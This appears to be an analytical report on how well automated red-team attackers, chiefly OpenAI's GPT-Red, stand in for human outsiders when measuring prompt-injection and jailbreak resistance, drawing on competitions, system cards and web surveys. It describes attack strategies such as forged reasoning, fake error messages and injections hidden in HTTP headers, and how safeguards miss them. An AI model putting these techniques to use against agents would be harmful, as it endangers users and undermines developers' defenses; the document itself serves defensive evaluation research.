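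Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, though several others were close to 4%. Most of the target models had their reasoning mode switched off, so this doesn't show how well the strategy works on a model that is reasoning. The best strategies also differed between tool use, coding and computer use, and only one ranked in the top three in more than one of these settings. A red team that tests only coding agents could therefore miss failures that matter in a shopping assistant.

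Outsiders who practice on weak models may also find different failures from those who attack strong ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had originally broken Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. None of the attacks that had originally broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that defeats strong safety training probably exploits a weakness many models share, while a weak model can fail in ways that stronger models have been trained to avoid.

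The same reruns show why one test per attack isn't enough to measure coverage. In some cases, rerunning an attack on the Claude or GPT model it had already broken worked only a little more than half the time. Suppose the red team and the outsiders find the same failures, and each attack works on half of its reruns. A developer who tries each of the outsiders' attacks once would confirm only half of them, and might conclude that the red team had found failures outsiders could not exploit. Trying each attack five times would confirm about 97%.

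### GPT-Red in the same scenarios

To test GPT-Red against GPT-5.1, OpenAI copied these scenarios and removed the text that people had planted. Wallace and colleagues announced that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of an inside attacker with outsiders, but the human figure is hard to interpret.

If 13% is the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded, it doesn't fit the competition's own data. Dziemian and colleagues saved 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine for any scenario. Twelve scenarios could supply only 108 attacks, so people must have broken the model in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or about 32%. The share is higher among the scenarios in which people faced GPT-5.1, because it joined only for the second main round.

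The 13% also cannot be the competition's success rate per attempt, which was at most 8.5% for any model. In the research paper, Wallace and colleagues call the quantity they compare an "average ASR" (attack success rate). It may be an average over the attacks that people submitted for judging. Those succeeded 12.8% of the time across all 13 models, though the rate for GPT-5.1 alone may differ. If the 13% is such an average, they are comparing a typical human submission with the best attack GPT-Red could produce after practice.

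The two sides also worked under different conditions. GPT-Red could test many draft attacks on GPT-5.1 and had a fixed list of scenarios. Participants chose which scenarios and disguised models to attack, and some had little experience. They competed for prizes across 13 models, so nobody had a particular reason to break GPT-5.1 in every scenario. The result is good evidence that GPT-Red is a stronger attacker than the average participant, but weaker evidence that it is stronger than all 464 together.

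Neither the paper nor the announcement reports how many scenarios both people and GPT-Red broke. GPT-Red's 84% and people's 13% add up to less than 100%, so the two could have broken entirely different scenarios. If people broke at least 32%, and OpenAI's copy matches the original, GPT-Red must have broken at least half of the scenarios that people did, because it missed only 16%.

Even if human attackers and GPT-Red broke all the same scenarios, that wouldn't show that they found the same failures. If a person gets an agent to approve a payment with a fake error message, and GPT-Red does it with forged reasoning, both have broken the scenario, but fixing one failure may not fix the other. OpenAI could answer much of this question by sorting both sets of successful attacks by the 27 strategies and publishing the overlap for each scenario. The overlap may be large, since GPT-5.6 showed resistance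 to the human attacks after training that included GPT-Red's attacks, but it also had a great deal of other training.

The test gave GPT-Red scenarios that people had already designed, so it also couldn't check Wallace and colleagues' warning that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't.

### When an automated attacker repeats itself

An attacker can succeed in many scenarios with only a few techniques. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which learn to write prompt injections through reinforcement learning. Both trained on the same 560 tasks against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer succeeded at least once in 33% of the tasks and PISmith in 69%. PISmith also produced more working attacks, 7,132 compared with 4,282.

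To see how varied these attacks were, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each one drew the agent away from its task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They then reduced the thousands of descriptions to a short list of basic techniques. Another model judged how completely these techniques explained each attack from ChatInject, a published method that forges the markers separating the parts of a conversation. Neither attacker had seen ChatInject. He and colleagues rescaled the judgments to run from 0 to 1, and the average serves as a coverage score, with ChatInject standing in for the outsider.

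The score would have risen throughout training if the attackers had kept discovering useful techniques. But RL-Hammer's score soon leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped improving or drifted down after the first 50 of its 250 training steps. Both attackers had rewards or adjustments meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so an attacker could satisfy them by rephrasing an old technique. When He and colleagues trained an attacker with an extra reward for successes that its earlier techniques didn't explain, its score reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

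The experiment uses one published method to represent all outside attackers, which is narrow, and its score depends on a language model's judgment. Still, it shows that a red team can have a high success rate but low coverage, and that rewarding new techniques increases coverage. GPT-Red's developers trained it against many targets to prevent a similar narrowing of its attacks. They describe those attacks as diverse from their own inspection, but report no comparable score.

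### Attacks that don't fit the test

The competition and most of GPT-Red's tests set what the attacker may change and which action counts as a success. This makes results comparable, but it excludes attacks that start with anything the attacker isn't allowed to change. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined two ordinary software flaws with an agent hijack, and worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

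According to OpenAI, CAISI at first judged the flaws useless, but CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes that judgment to OpenAI's engineers. Either way, a test that scored each flaw separately would also have rated them useless.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Twenty weaknesses that are harmless on their own form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A person experienced in both software security and language models can guess which few are worth trying.

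When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, it found universal jailbreaks and also mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its products, which let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI says testing the complete product was especially useful here. A red team that studied only the model and its filters would have missed these mistakes, even if it could read every reasoning trace.

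Both institutes had help that ordinary outsiders lack, so these cases don't show how often members of the public find such combinations. They do show that a red team can find every failure within a fixed test and still miss an entire class of failures outside it. Capture-recapture can't correct this, because if neither team may touch the software around the model, neither can find the failures that involve it, and the formula estimates only the number of failures that can be found within the test.

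### What attackers do on the live web

Competitors and government experts may themselves be poor stand-ins for real attackers. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues drew on three industry case studies and argued that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice mostly use simple tactics. The paper predates most language-model agents, but recent surveys of the web are fairly consistent with its argument.

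In 2026 Google searched for prompt injections on public websites. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google drew on a collection of 2 to 3 billion pages a month, focused on static sites such as blogs and forums, and excluded social media. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that most of the injections came from individual site owners who "seemed to be running experiments or pranks". Some were meant to delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought the example it gave was probably too simple to work.

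A developer cares more about which attacks work than about how many are attempted. Counting every attempt equally would make an inside attacker that wrote elaborate forged reasoning a poor match for these site owners, even if it reproduced the few attacks that succeeded. Suppose 990 of 1,000 planted texts are crude and all fail, while five of the other ten succeed. A red team that reproduced all the crude texts and no others would cover 99% of the attempts and none of the successes. The developer could also weight each successful attack by the harm it causes, since one stolen password may matter more than hundreds of pranks.

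Google's search method also favored familiar attacks. SecurityWeek reports that Google looked for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches. This method can measure how often people reuse known attacks but is likely to miss new ones. It also can't find attacks that criminals send by email or show only to particular visitors. The search found few advanced attacks, but this is weak evidence that they are rare elsewhere.

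A second survey found that attackers often hide their text where a red team might not look. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 15,000 injections from live sites. Only 1.5% were plainly visible to a person reading the page, according to trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026). About 51% were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, which browsers don't display.

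That share is uncertain. Khodayari and colleagues combined a general sample of the web with pages already selected for suspicious signs, and they accepted matches in headers by rule, without reviewing each one. They describe their count as a lower bound. The survey also records what people planted, including header content that an agent would never read if it received only the text of a page.

An agent that downloads pages with a programming tool might read the headers, though. In GPT-Red's browsing scenarios, the attacker edits the text of a website, so they would not test attacks through headers. A developer could check which of its agents pass headers to the model, and let its red team plant text there.

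## Does a model trained against an inside attacker hold up against others?

After a developer fixes the failures a red team found, most of the remaining failures are ones that team tends to miss, so repeating the same test is a poor way to find them.

### A perfect score after repairs

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests an agent in 100 scenarios, and outsiders could break it in 20 of them. The inside attacker breaks it in 12 of those 20 and in five others, so the inside test estimates a success rate of 17% for outsiders, close to the true 20%. The developer then fixes all 17 failures. The inside attacker can no longer break the agent in any scenario, but outsiders can still break it in eight. The fixes stopped more than half of the outsiders' successes, but the inside test now underestimates their success rate by 8 percentage points, up from 3.

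The outcome changes if training also protects similar scenarios, or if it only teaches the model to spot the inside attacker's wording.

| Effect of the repairs | Inside attacker breaks | Outsiders break |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs yet | 17 | 20 |
| Fix the 17 scenarios and nothing else | 0 | 8 |
| Also fix half of the 8 that the inside attacker missed | 0 | 4 |
| Also fix three quarters of those 8 | 0 | 2 |
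| Fix the 17 only against the inside attacker's wording, so that rewording reopens 4 of the 12 shared ones | 0 | 12 |

If the inside attacker doesn't change its attack, it scores zero after every kind of repair, so the developer can't tell from its score which row applies.

Repairs are also likely to generalize least to the failures that differ most from those the inside attacker found. Suppose five of the eight missed scenarios involve planted text much like the text in the repaired scenarios, and the other three involve instructions hidden in images, which the inside attacker never tried. If the repairs also fix four of the five text scenarios but none of the image scenarios, outsiders can still break four scenarios, three of them through images.

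### How OpenAI trained and tested GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and Wallace and colleagues tested in several ways how far the resulting resistance extends. They ran each attack in a set several times against a model and ranked the attacks by how often they worked. They added the weaker half to GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning and kept the stronger half for testing. They also left out of training one dataset from each broad kind of task, such as web search, and all agentic coding, in which a model uses tools to work on software.

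| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Could they adjust to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of the attacks, held-out datasets and held-out coding tasks | GPT-Red | No | GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
| Direct prompt injections | GPT-Red | Yes | 0.05% of attempts worked |
| OpenAI's copy of the public competition | GPT-Red | Yes | Under 4% of attempts worked |
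| Forged reasoning | A GPT-Red training run that specialized in it | No | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Attacks recorded in the competition | People | No | None worked |

The held-out sets are the most informative about generalization. On the set where the model did worst, almost half of the attacks still worked. This rate is higher than for a typical GPT-Red attack because Wallace and colleagues picked strong attacks, and they note that grading errors and ambiguous cases can keep any model from scoring 100%. The test was demanding because the attacks were stronger than those used in training, so a model that had only learned to spot the weaker ones would do badly. But although the held-out sets have different tasks and scenarios from the training data, they don't include an attacker with different habits, as an outsider would have.

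GPT-Red could practice on GPT-5.6 in two of the tests. Direct injections succeeded in 0.05% of attempts, or one in 2,000, according to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red. Planted text worked much more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's averages for the model's three versions as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. An average near 4% could mean that attacks work every time in 4% of scenarios or that they work 4% of the time in every scenario. A persistent attacker would succeed in few scenarios in the first case and in nearly all of them in the second.

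Although GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 in these tests, it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so it had learned its strategies on targets with different weaknesses. In a smaller self-play experiment, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success dip whenever the target learned to resist its current strategy, before the attacker switched to new ones. A test of GPT-5.6 soon after it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks may have measured the attacker's success during such a dip. OpenAI could check by training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and repeating the test. It plans to train stronger attackers on its more resistant models.

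The comparison with GPT-5.1 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because the two models differ in many other ways and the models in between had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. A controlled experiment in the same paper is better evidence. Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller model in the GPT-5 series against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could practice on the target, and one that kept learning through self-play. Self-play produced the fastest improvement and the most resistant model. However, five of the six benchmarks for direct injections consisted of attacks by OpenAI's own attacker models. The experiment therefore supports self-play over fixed attackers, but gives less reason to expect the same advantage against human attackers.

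### Why replaying old attacks proves little

Rerunning the recorded human attacks on GPT-5.6 only partly reproduces what real outsiders do. People wrote those attacks in 2025 while working on other models, and when a draft failed, they could read that model's response and change the attack. The rerun tests only the final text, whereas new participants would read GPT-5.6's responses and revise their attacks accordingly.

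OpenAI's own results suggest that such replays are a poor guide to how a model will handle new attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for ChatGPT's August models, includes a test of known prompt injections in connectors, which link the model to outside services such as email. GPT-5.6 Sol and the original GPT-5.5 Instant resisted all of them, and GPT-5.3 Instant resisted 99.8%. Yet GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. The Instant versions are not identical to the models GPT-Red attacked, but Nasr and colleagues had found the same pattern when they broke training-based defenses that did well on fixed lists of attacks.

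The August card also reports that both GPT-5.6 models did about as well as recent predecessors in jailbreak tests where the attacker adapts over several turns. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and long conversations than on prompt injection, so one possible explanation is that GPT-5.6 improved mainly against the kind of attack it had trained against. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI is still revising the test and calls the results directional.

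### Narrow attackers and the models they train

In theory, training an attacker and a target together can produce a target that no attacker can break. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a game in which a judge scores every answer from −1 to 1. The target tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. A plain refusal scores 0, and an unsafe answer scores below 0.

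Suppose the players reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. The target could refuse everything, so its average score must be at least 0. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could push the average below 0 by sending that prompt every time. That would contradict the equilibrium, so no such prompt exists.

The proof covers every possible prompt, but a trained attacker tries only those that its training has made likely. Training can therefore stall because the attacker has stopped producing new kinds of prompts. Its low success rate would then look like an equilibrium, even if many untried prompts would still make the target fail. The guarantee also depends on the judge, since a harmful answer that the judge labels safe doesn't count as a failure.

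Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed target produced less varied attacks as training went on. For example, it kept proposing disinformation campaigns even when given unrelated subjects. Attackers trained through self-play produced attacks that were 21.8% more varied, measured by similarity in meaning.

Self-play doesn't always prevent this. Wallace and colleagues added more targets to GPT-Red's training because attackers that faced only one had narrowed in the same way. They also trained attackers against a fixed target in a separate experiment. These attackers did better mainly against that target and worse against others, and they were more likely to repeat themselves, although the paper gives no figures.

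Training against a narrow set of attacks can also leave a model less resistant to other kinds. Mazeika and colleagues' R2D2, trained only against GCG, resisted GCG far better than it resisted attacks in ordinary language. Liu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model to resist jailbreaks in two ways, on a fixed collection of attacks and through self-play. The fixed-attack model soon resisted nearly all the attacks in its collection. But disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public test set, succeeded against it 43% of the time, compared with 24% for the self-play model. Part of that difference may come from the self-play model's greater caution, since it complied with 81% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 89% for the fixed-attack model.

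He and colleagues tested whether training against a more successful attacker makes a model more resistant. They trained two small models on prompt injections found by RL-Hammer and PISmith, then attacked them with three methods absent from their training. ChatInject uses prewritten text, while TAP and a genetic search revise their attacks up to about 250 times per task. PIPETTE-Red is the attacker that He and colleagues rewarded for new techniques. The table gives the share of 40 tasks broken by whichever of the three methods did best.

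| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of good examples | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of good examples | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

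PISmith had broken more of the training tasks than RL-Hammer on both models, but training against its attacks produced the less resistant model in three of the four comparisons. Only one of those three differences is large, at 19 broken tasks compared with 11. The other two are one and two tasks out of 40, which could easily be chance.

Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave a more consistent advantage, with the best result in every row. PIPETTE-Red also had the highest success rate and supplied the most attacks, so variety may not fully explain the advantage. But if success rate alone explained the results, PISmith's attacks would have produced more resistant models than RL-Hammer's.

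Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 40% to 15%. An agent that does less is harder to misuse, so the low figures for imitation are weaker evidence of a good defense than they seem.

The full method from He and colleagues avoids most of this loss and provides the clearest evidence that resistance can carry over to different attackers. Training cut the genetic search's success rate on the 40 tasks from 92.5% to 10% against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and from 70% to 5% against Qwen3.6-27B. The search had played no part in the training, and it adapted to the trained models.

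However, their attacker was weak, because a model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks. Its genetic search broke an 8-billion-parameter model protected by MetaSecAlign on only 12.5% of tasks, while Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 96% of cases against the same defense in a different test. The search also used its standard instructions, which were not tailored to He and colleagues' training method. A stronger attacker that knew the method might find many more failures.

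### Does the model know who is speaking?

Whether resistance carries over to other attackers depends on what the model has learned. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could resist a command hidden in a web page. It could recognize that the text came from a web page and therefore has no authority, however it is worded, or it could recognize that the text resembles attacks from its training. The first would also protect against new kinds of attack, but the second would fail against attacks sufficiently unlike those in training.

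Ye and colleagues argue that current defenses rely on memory. They trained a classifier to detect which part of a conversation a model takes a text to be. When they placed text written in a user's style between markers that identified it as a tool's output, the classifier still gave it an average probability of 76% to 88% of being the user's, depending on the model. They then made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file. The success rate rose from 2% when the model was least inclined to take the planted command for the user's to 70% when it was most inclined to.

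If training leaves this confusion in place, they argue, developers have to anticipate every new way of disguising an attack. The training would also have drawbacks. A model that can't distinguish forged reasoning from its own would have to distrust both, and one that learned to suspect all requests to upload files would resist its user's legitimate ones.

Wallace and colleagues are more optimistic. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with the developer above the user and the user above tools, and GPT-Red supplies difficult cases in many settings. GPT-5.6's resistance on held-out datasets suggests that it learned more than a list of attacks. OpenAI also reports that the model kept its general abilities and didn't start refusing legitimate requests, which is evidence against the cruder kinds of suspicion that Ye and colleagues predict.

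The reasoning traces that Wallace and colleagues print support both views. In one, GPT-5.6 decides to ignore an injection "in tool output, as untrusted", which is a judgment about its source. In another, it dismisses "weird injected tool output instructions", which is a judgment about both the source and how the text looks. However, traces don't reliably show what caused a decision.

Neither explanation has been confirmed for GPT-5.6. Ye and colleagues tested earlier OpenAI models, and they used their classifier only on open models because it needs access to a model's internal numbers. Either explanation would predict the rise in resistance to forged reasoning, from 5.2% to 95.9%, in a model trained on many examples of it. The held-out results look more like a mixture of the two. Memory of weak attacks should help little against strong ones on unfamiliar tasks, while reliably recognizing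 the source of text should help almost everywhere.

A more direct test would give the model the same instruction twice, once in the user's message and once in a web page, written in a style that no training attack had used. A model that keeps track of the source would follow the first and ignore the second. OpenAI could also apply Ye and colleagues' classifier to GPT-5.6 before and after the training, to see whether the confusion had decreased. Access to the weights would give an inside tester an advantage here, because a failed attack doesn't show which kind of resistance stopped it.

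He and colleagues train their agent to make two checks before each action. It looks in the latest tool output for instructions or attempts to redirect the task, and it verifies that the planned action serves a goal the user authorized. Tool output can supply information for that goal but can't add a new one. The second check could stop an attack that the first missed. But the agent still has to identify which text is the user's request, and an attacker who imitates the user could exploit any confusion about that.

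### Tests by outsiders

Several organizations outside OpenAI have tested GPT-5.6 and related models. According to Penligent, a security company, the GPT-5.6 system card describes more than a month of testing by four private red-team organizations, beginning on June 3, 2026. The organizations combined human expertise with automated methods and focused on attacks that worked across many examples. OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on A100 chips, or about 80 years on a single chip.

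OpenAI reports that it dealt with the four organizations' findings before launch. This presumably made the model safer, but repairing known failures doesn't show how many others remain. Penligent reports no success rates and points out that fixing the reported attacks doesn't rule out related variants.

According to Digital Today, UK AISI's testers took about six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, then got dangerous answers to every malicious prompt they had prepared. GPT-5.5 had already been trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, so a model with such training can still be vulnerable to skilled people. However, the testers used jailbreaks, while that training was mainly meant to stop prompt injection. They also didn't test a version of GPT-5.5 without that training.

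Other outside evaluations addressed different questions. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured how well those two models and GPT-5.6 Sol could break into a simulated company network, with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The outside evaluations in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra include tests of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor its reasoning. A model's skill at attacking computers doesn't show how well it resists attack, and a model that pursues the right goals can still mistake a planted instruction for one from its user.

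OpenAI reported that a later model, GPT-6 Sol, resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). These are OpenAI's own figures, so they don't show how the model would fare against attackers OpenAI didn't choose.

None of these tests isolates the effect of training against GPT-Red. To measure it, OpenAI would need two versions of a model that differed only in whether their training included GPT-Red's attacks. Outsiders would attack both versions with new methods, without knowing which was which. They would get the same number of tries on each and could revise their attacks after each failure. GPT-Red would also attack both versions. If the training reduced GPT-Red's success much more than the outsiders', the resistance would be largely specific to GPT-Red.

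## What do published attack success rates say about outside attackers?

Until a developer runs such a comparison, anyone judging a model has to rely on the attack success rates in system cards, the documents developers publish with new models. These rates mean little unless the reader knows who attacked, what they could see and change, how many tries they had, which safeguards were on, and what counted as a success.

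### One model, several success rates

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a prompt injection test in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. Shade had 200 tries per scenario to refine its attack. With the model's reasoning switched on, it got these results:

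| Safeguards | Success after one try | Scenarios broken within 200 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Classifiers that detect planted instructions and warn the model | 9.7% | 57.1% |

The 9.7% and 78.6% figures both correctly describe the same model, even when quoted alone. Anthropic doesn't say whether Shade could read Opus 4.6's reasoning, so we can't tell from these figures whether access to the reasoning traces helped.

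Anthropic expects lower success rates in real use, because the attacker was optimized against Claude, the scenarios were simple, and the model could always find the planted text. That is reasonable if outsiders attack in the same way as Shade, but the results depended heavily on the attacker. Attacks on Opus 4.5 had a 0% success rate in an earlier version of the test, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. Against Opus 4.6, with reasoning on and no added safeguards, the original attacker also had a 0% success rate, while the new one reached 78.6% within 200 tries. Anthropic doesn't say whether the scenarios changed too. If they didn't, an outsider as skilled as the new attacker could have succeeded in most of the scenarios where the original attacker had always failed.

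### Why 200 tries didn't break every scenario

If every try had an independent 17.8% chance of working, the chance of failing 200 times in a row would be 0.822²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷. Shade would then have broken every scenario, but it failed in 21.4% of them.

The test probably used 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic gives for the same kind of test on Claude Opus 4.8. If so, Shade broke 11 of the 14 without safeguards and 8 with them. The 17.8% must then be an average over many tries, since one try per scenario could only give a multiple of about 7.1%.

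If the average covers all the tries, attacks in the 11 broken scenarios worked on 22.7% of tries. The published figures don't show how evenly those successes were spread. If all 11 scenarios had the same rate, an attacker would need four or five tries on average to succeed in each. But the two published numbers would be the same if attacks worked on every try in two scenarios and on 5.5% of tries in the other nine, where an attacker would need about 18 tries on average.

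Opus 4.6 may have been much more resistant in the three unbroken scenarios, or Shade may have got stuck on an approach that didn't work. Shade could build each try on the last, which usually helps, but it could also have spent all 200 tries refining one bad idea. An outsider who started from a different idea might then succeed quickly. Even if all 200 tries had been independent, their failure wouldn't rule out a success rate of 1.5% per try, since an attacker with that rate would fail 200 times in a row about 5% of the time.

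The safeguards cut the average success rate by almost half, but they helped more in some scenarios than in others. In the eight scenarios that Shade could still break, about one try in six worked. With so few scenarios, small differences can be due to chance. On Opus 4.8, switching the safeguards on appeared to raise the share of broken scenarios from 50.0% to 57.1%, which Anthropic attributes to one scenario going from no successes in 200 tries to one.

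### What changed with newer models

Later system cards report the same two measures. These results are for models with reasoning on and no added safeguards, and each scenario allowed 200 tries.

| Model | Setting | Successful tries | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 0.43% | 3 of 14 |
| Opus 4.7 | Computer use | 0.46% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
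| Opus 5 | Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeed at almost the same average rate in computer use and coding, but the successes are spread very differently across scenarios. In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where one try in 13 worked. In coding, the roughly 45 successes came from 13 scenarios, where one try in 58 worked. An outsider with 200 tries at a randomly chosen scenario would therefore succeed about a third of the time in coding and one time in 14 in computer use.

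The two attackers also had different access. Anthropic says the computer-use attacker was optimized directly against the test scenarios, while the coding attacker practiced against older models on the coding scenarios before it attacked Opus 5. The coding result therefore partly measures how well that practice transferred to Opus 5. An attacker trained on Opus 5 would probably have done better.

The history of the coding test is another reason to be careful with low figures. In February 2026, Shade failed to break Opus 4.6 in any coding scenario, even with 200 tries and no safeguards. Because Shade could not find successful attacks on the latest models, Gray Swan trained a stronger version against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. That version broke Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios with reasoning on and in 38 with it off. Opus 4.8 may be less resistant than Opus 4.6, but the earlier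 result was clearly poor evidence of what a better attacker could do.

Something similar happened with web browsing. The attack success rate against Opus 4.8 was close to zero on Anthropic's automated test, so the company had professional red-teamers develop new attacks against Opus 4.7 in more complex web environments. When Anthropic tried these attacks on Opus 4.8 without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, and in 81 of 129 environments at least one of ten attempts succeeded. The new environments may explain part of the increase, but Anthropic warns that attacks developed on Opus 4.7 may miss weaknesses specific to other models.

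Opus 5 resisted these browser attacks much better. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments. With "auto mode", which screens incoming text for planted instructions and blocks dangerous actions, they succeeded in none. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took its headline from that zero. But auto mode is responsible for much of that result, because Claude Mythos 5 also had zero failures with it, compared with failures in 71 environments without safeguards. Even for environments and attacks like these, zero failures in 129 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone tried to develop attacks specifically against auto mode, as a determined outsider would.

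Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) points out that the differences are mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Anyone reporting a jailbreak rate in those areas therefore has to specify which product the attacker faced.

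### Would real attackers do worse?

Anthropic calls its tests "deliberately permissive". The test attackers get many tries and can optimize against the exact scenarios, while real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may expose them. This is a good reason to expect outsiders to succeed less often than the published rates when a company runs its agent privately. It is a weaker reason for a product on general sale, such as Anthropic's browser extension, because outsiders can practice on it.

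Prompt injection also gives attackers extra tries, since one planted text can reach many agents. If a text works on one agent in 1,000 and 10,000 agents read it, the attacker can expect ten successes without sending any queries.

An outside attacker's success also depends on how often agents come across the planted text. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 tries per environment and counted only the attacks that the model encountered. Opus 4.5 followed 8.0% of them without safeguards and 1.4% with the newest safeguards. If only one agent in ten would have opened the page with the planted text, the 8.0% would correspond to 0.8% of all agents given that task. The 0.8% figure is better for forecasting harm, while the 8.0% figure is better for judging the model.

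### Comparing companies

VentureBeat noted that the Opus 4.6 card breaks down attack success rates by type of agent, number of attempts and safeguard setting. These rates are still hard to compare with another company's, because the attackers and scenarios are rarely the same.

An exception is a benchmark developed by Gray Swan, UK AISI, CAISI and several AI companies. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that people wrote in a public competition, selected because they worked on several models. Anthropic reports these results:

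| Model | Success after one try | Success within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The failures are unevenly spread here too. If every try against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of working, 38% of attackers would succeed within 15 tries, almost twice the reported share.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is some of the best public evidence on whether training against an inside attacker protects a model from outsiders. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model then resisted every recorded attack from the 2025 competition. The attacks in this benchmark date from early 2026, before GPT-5.6 was released, so the attackers could not practice on it, but some of their attacks still worked. Attackers who could adapt to GPT-5.6 would presumably do better, unless OpenAI's monitoring stopped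 them.

The comparison with Claude is less certain. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may have included such safeguards. This should have put Claude at a disadvantage, but Anthropic also helped develop the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because competitors had tried their attacks on that model while writing them.

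OpenAI's test of GPT-Red on a copy of the 2025 competition left out system-level safeguards, which, as Wallace and colleagues rightly say, "inflates" the success rate. But the test also used one attacker and a fixed set of scenarios, which could make the measured rate too low. Without further tests, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

A live competition comes closer to measuring what outside attackers can do. Gray Swan ran a one-week contest in which expert red-teamers attacked models from several companies, including Opus 4.8, in 12 scenarios. The organizers accepted at most one successful attack per person for each scenario and model. They also hid the models' names, so participants, unlike real outsiders, did not know which product they were attacking. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was more resistant than Sonnet 4.6 and less resistant than Opus 4.7. Anthropic released Opus 5 before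 the contest for that model was ready.

Independent tests can also reveal patterns that internal ones miss. In an older Gray Swan benchmark, turning on Opus 4.6's reasoning raised the attack success rate within 100 tries from 14.8% to 21.7%. None of Anthropic's other tests showed this increase. Gray Swan kept the scenarios and the model's answers private, which prevented Anthropic from training on them but also made it harder to find the cause.

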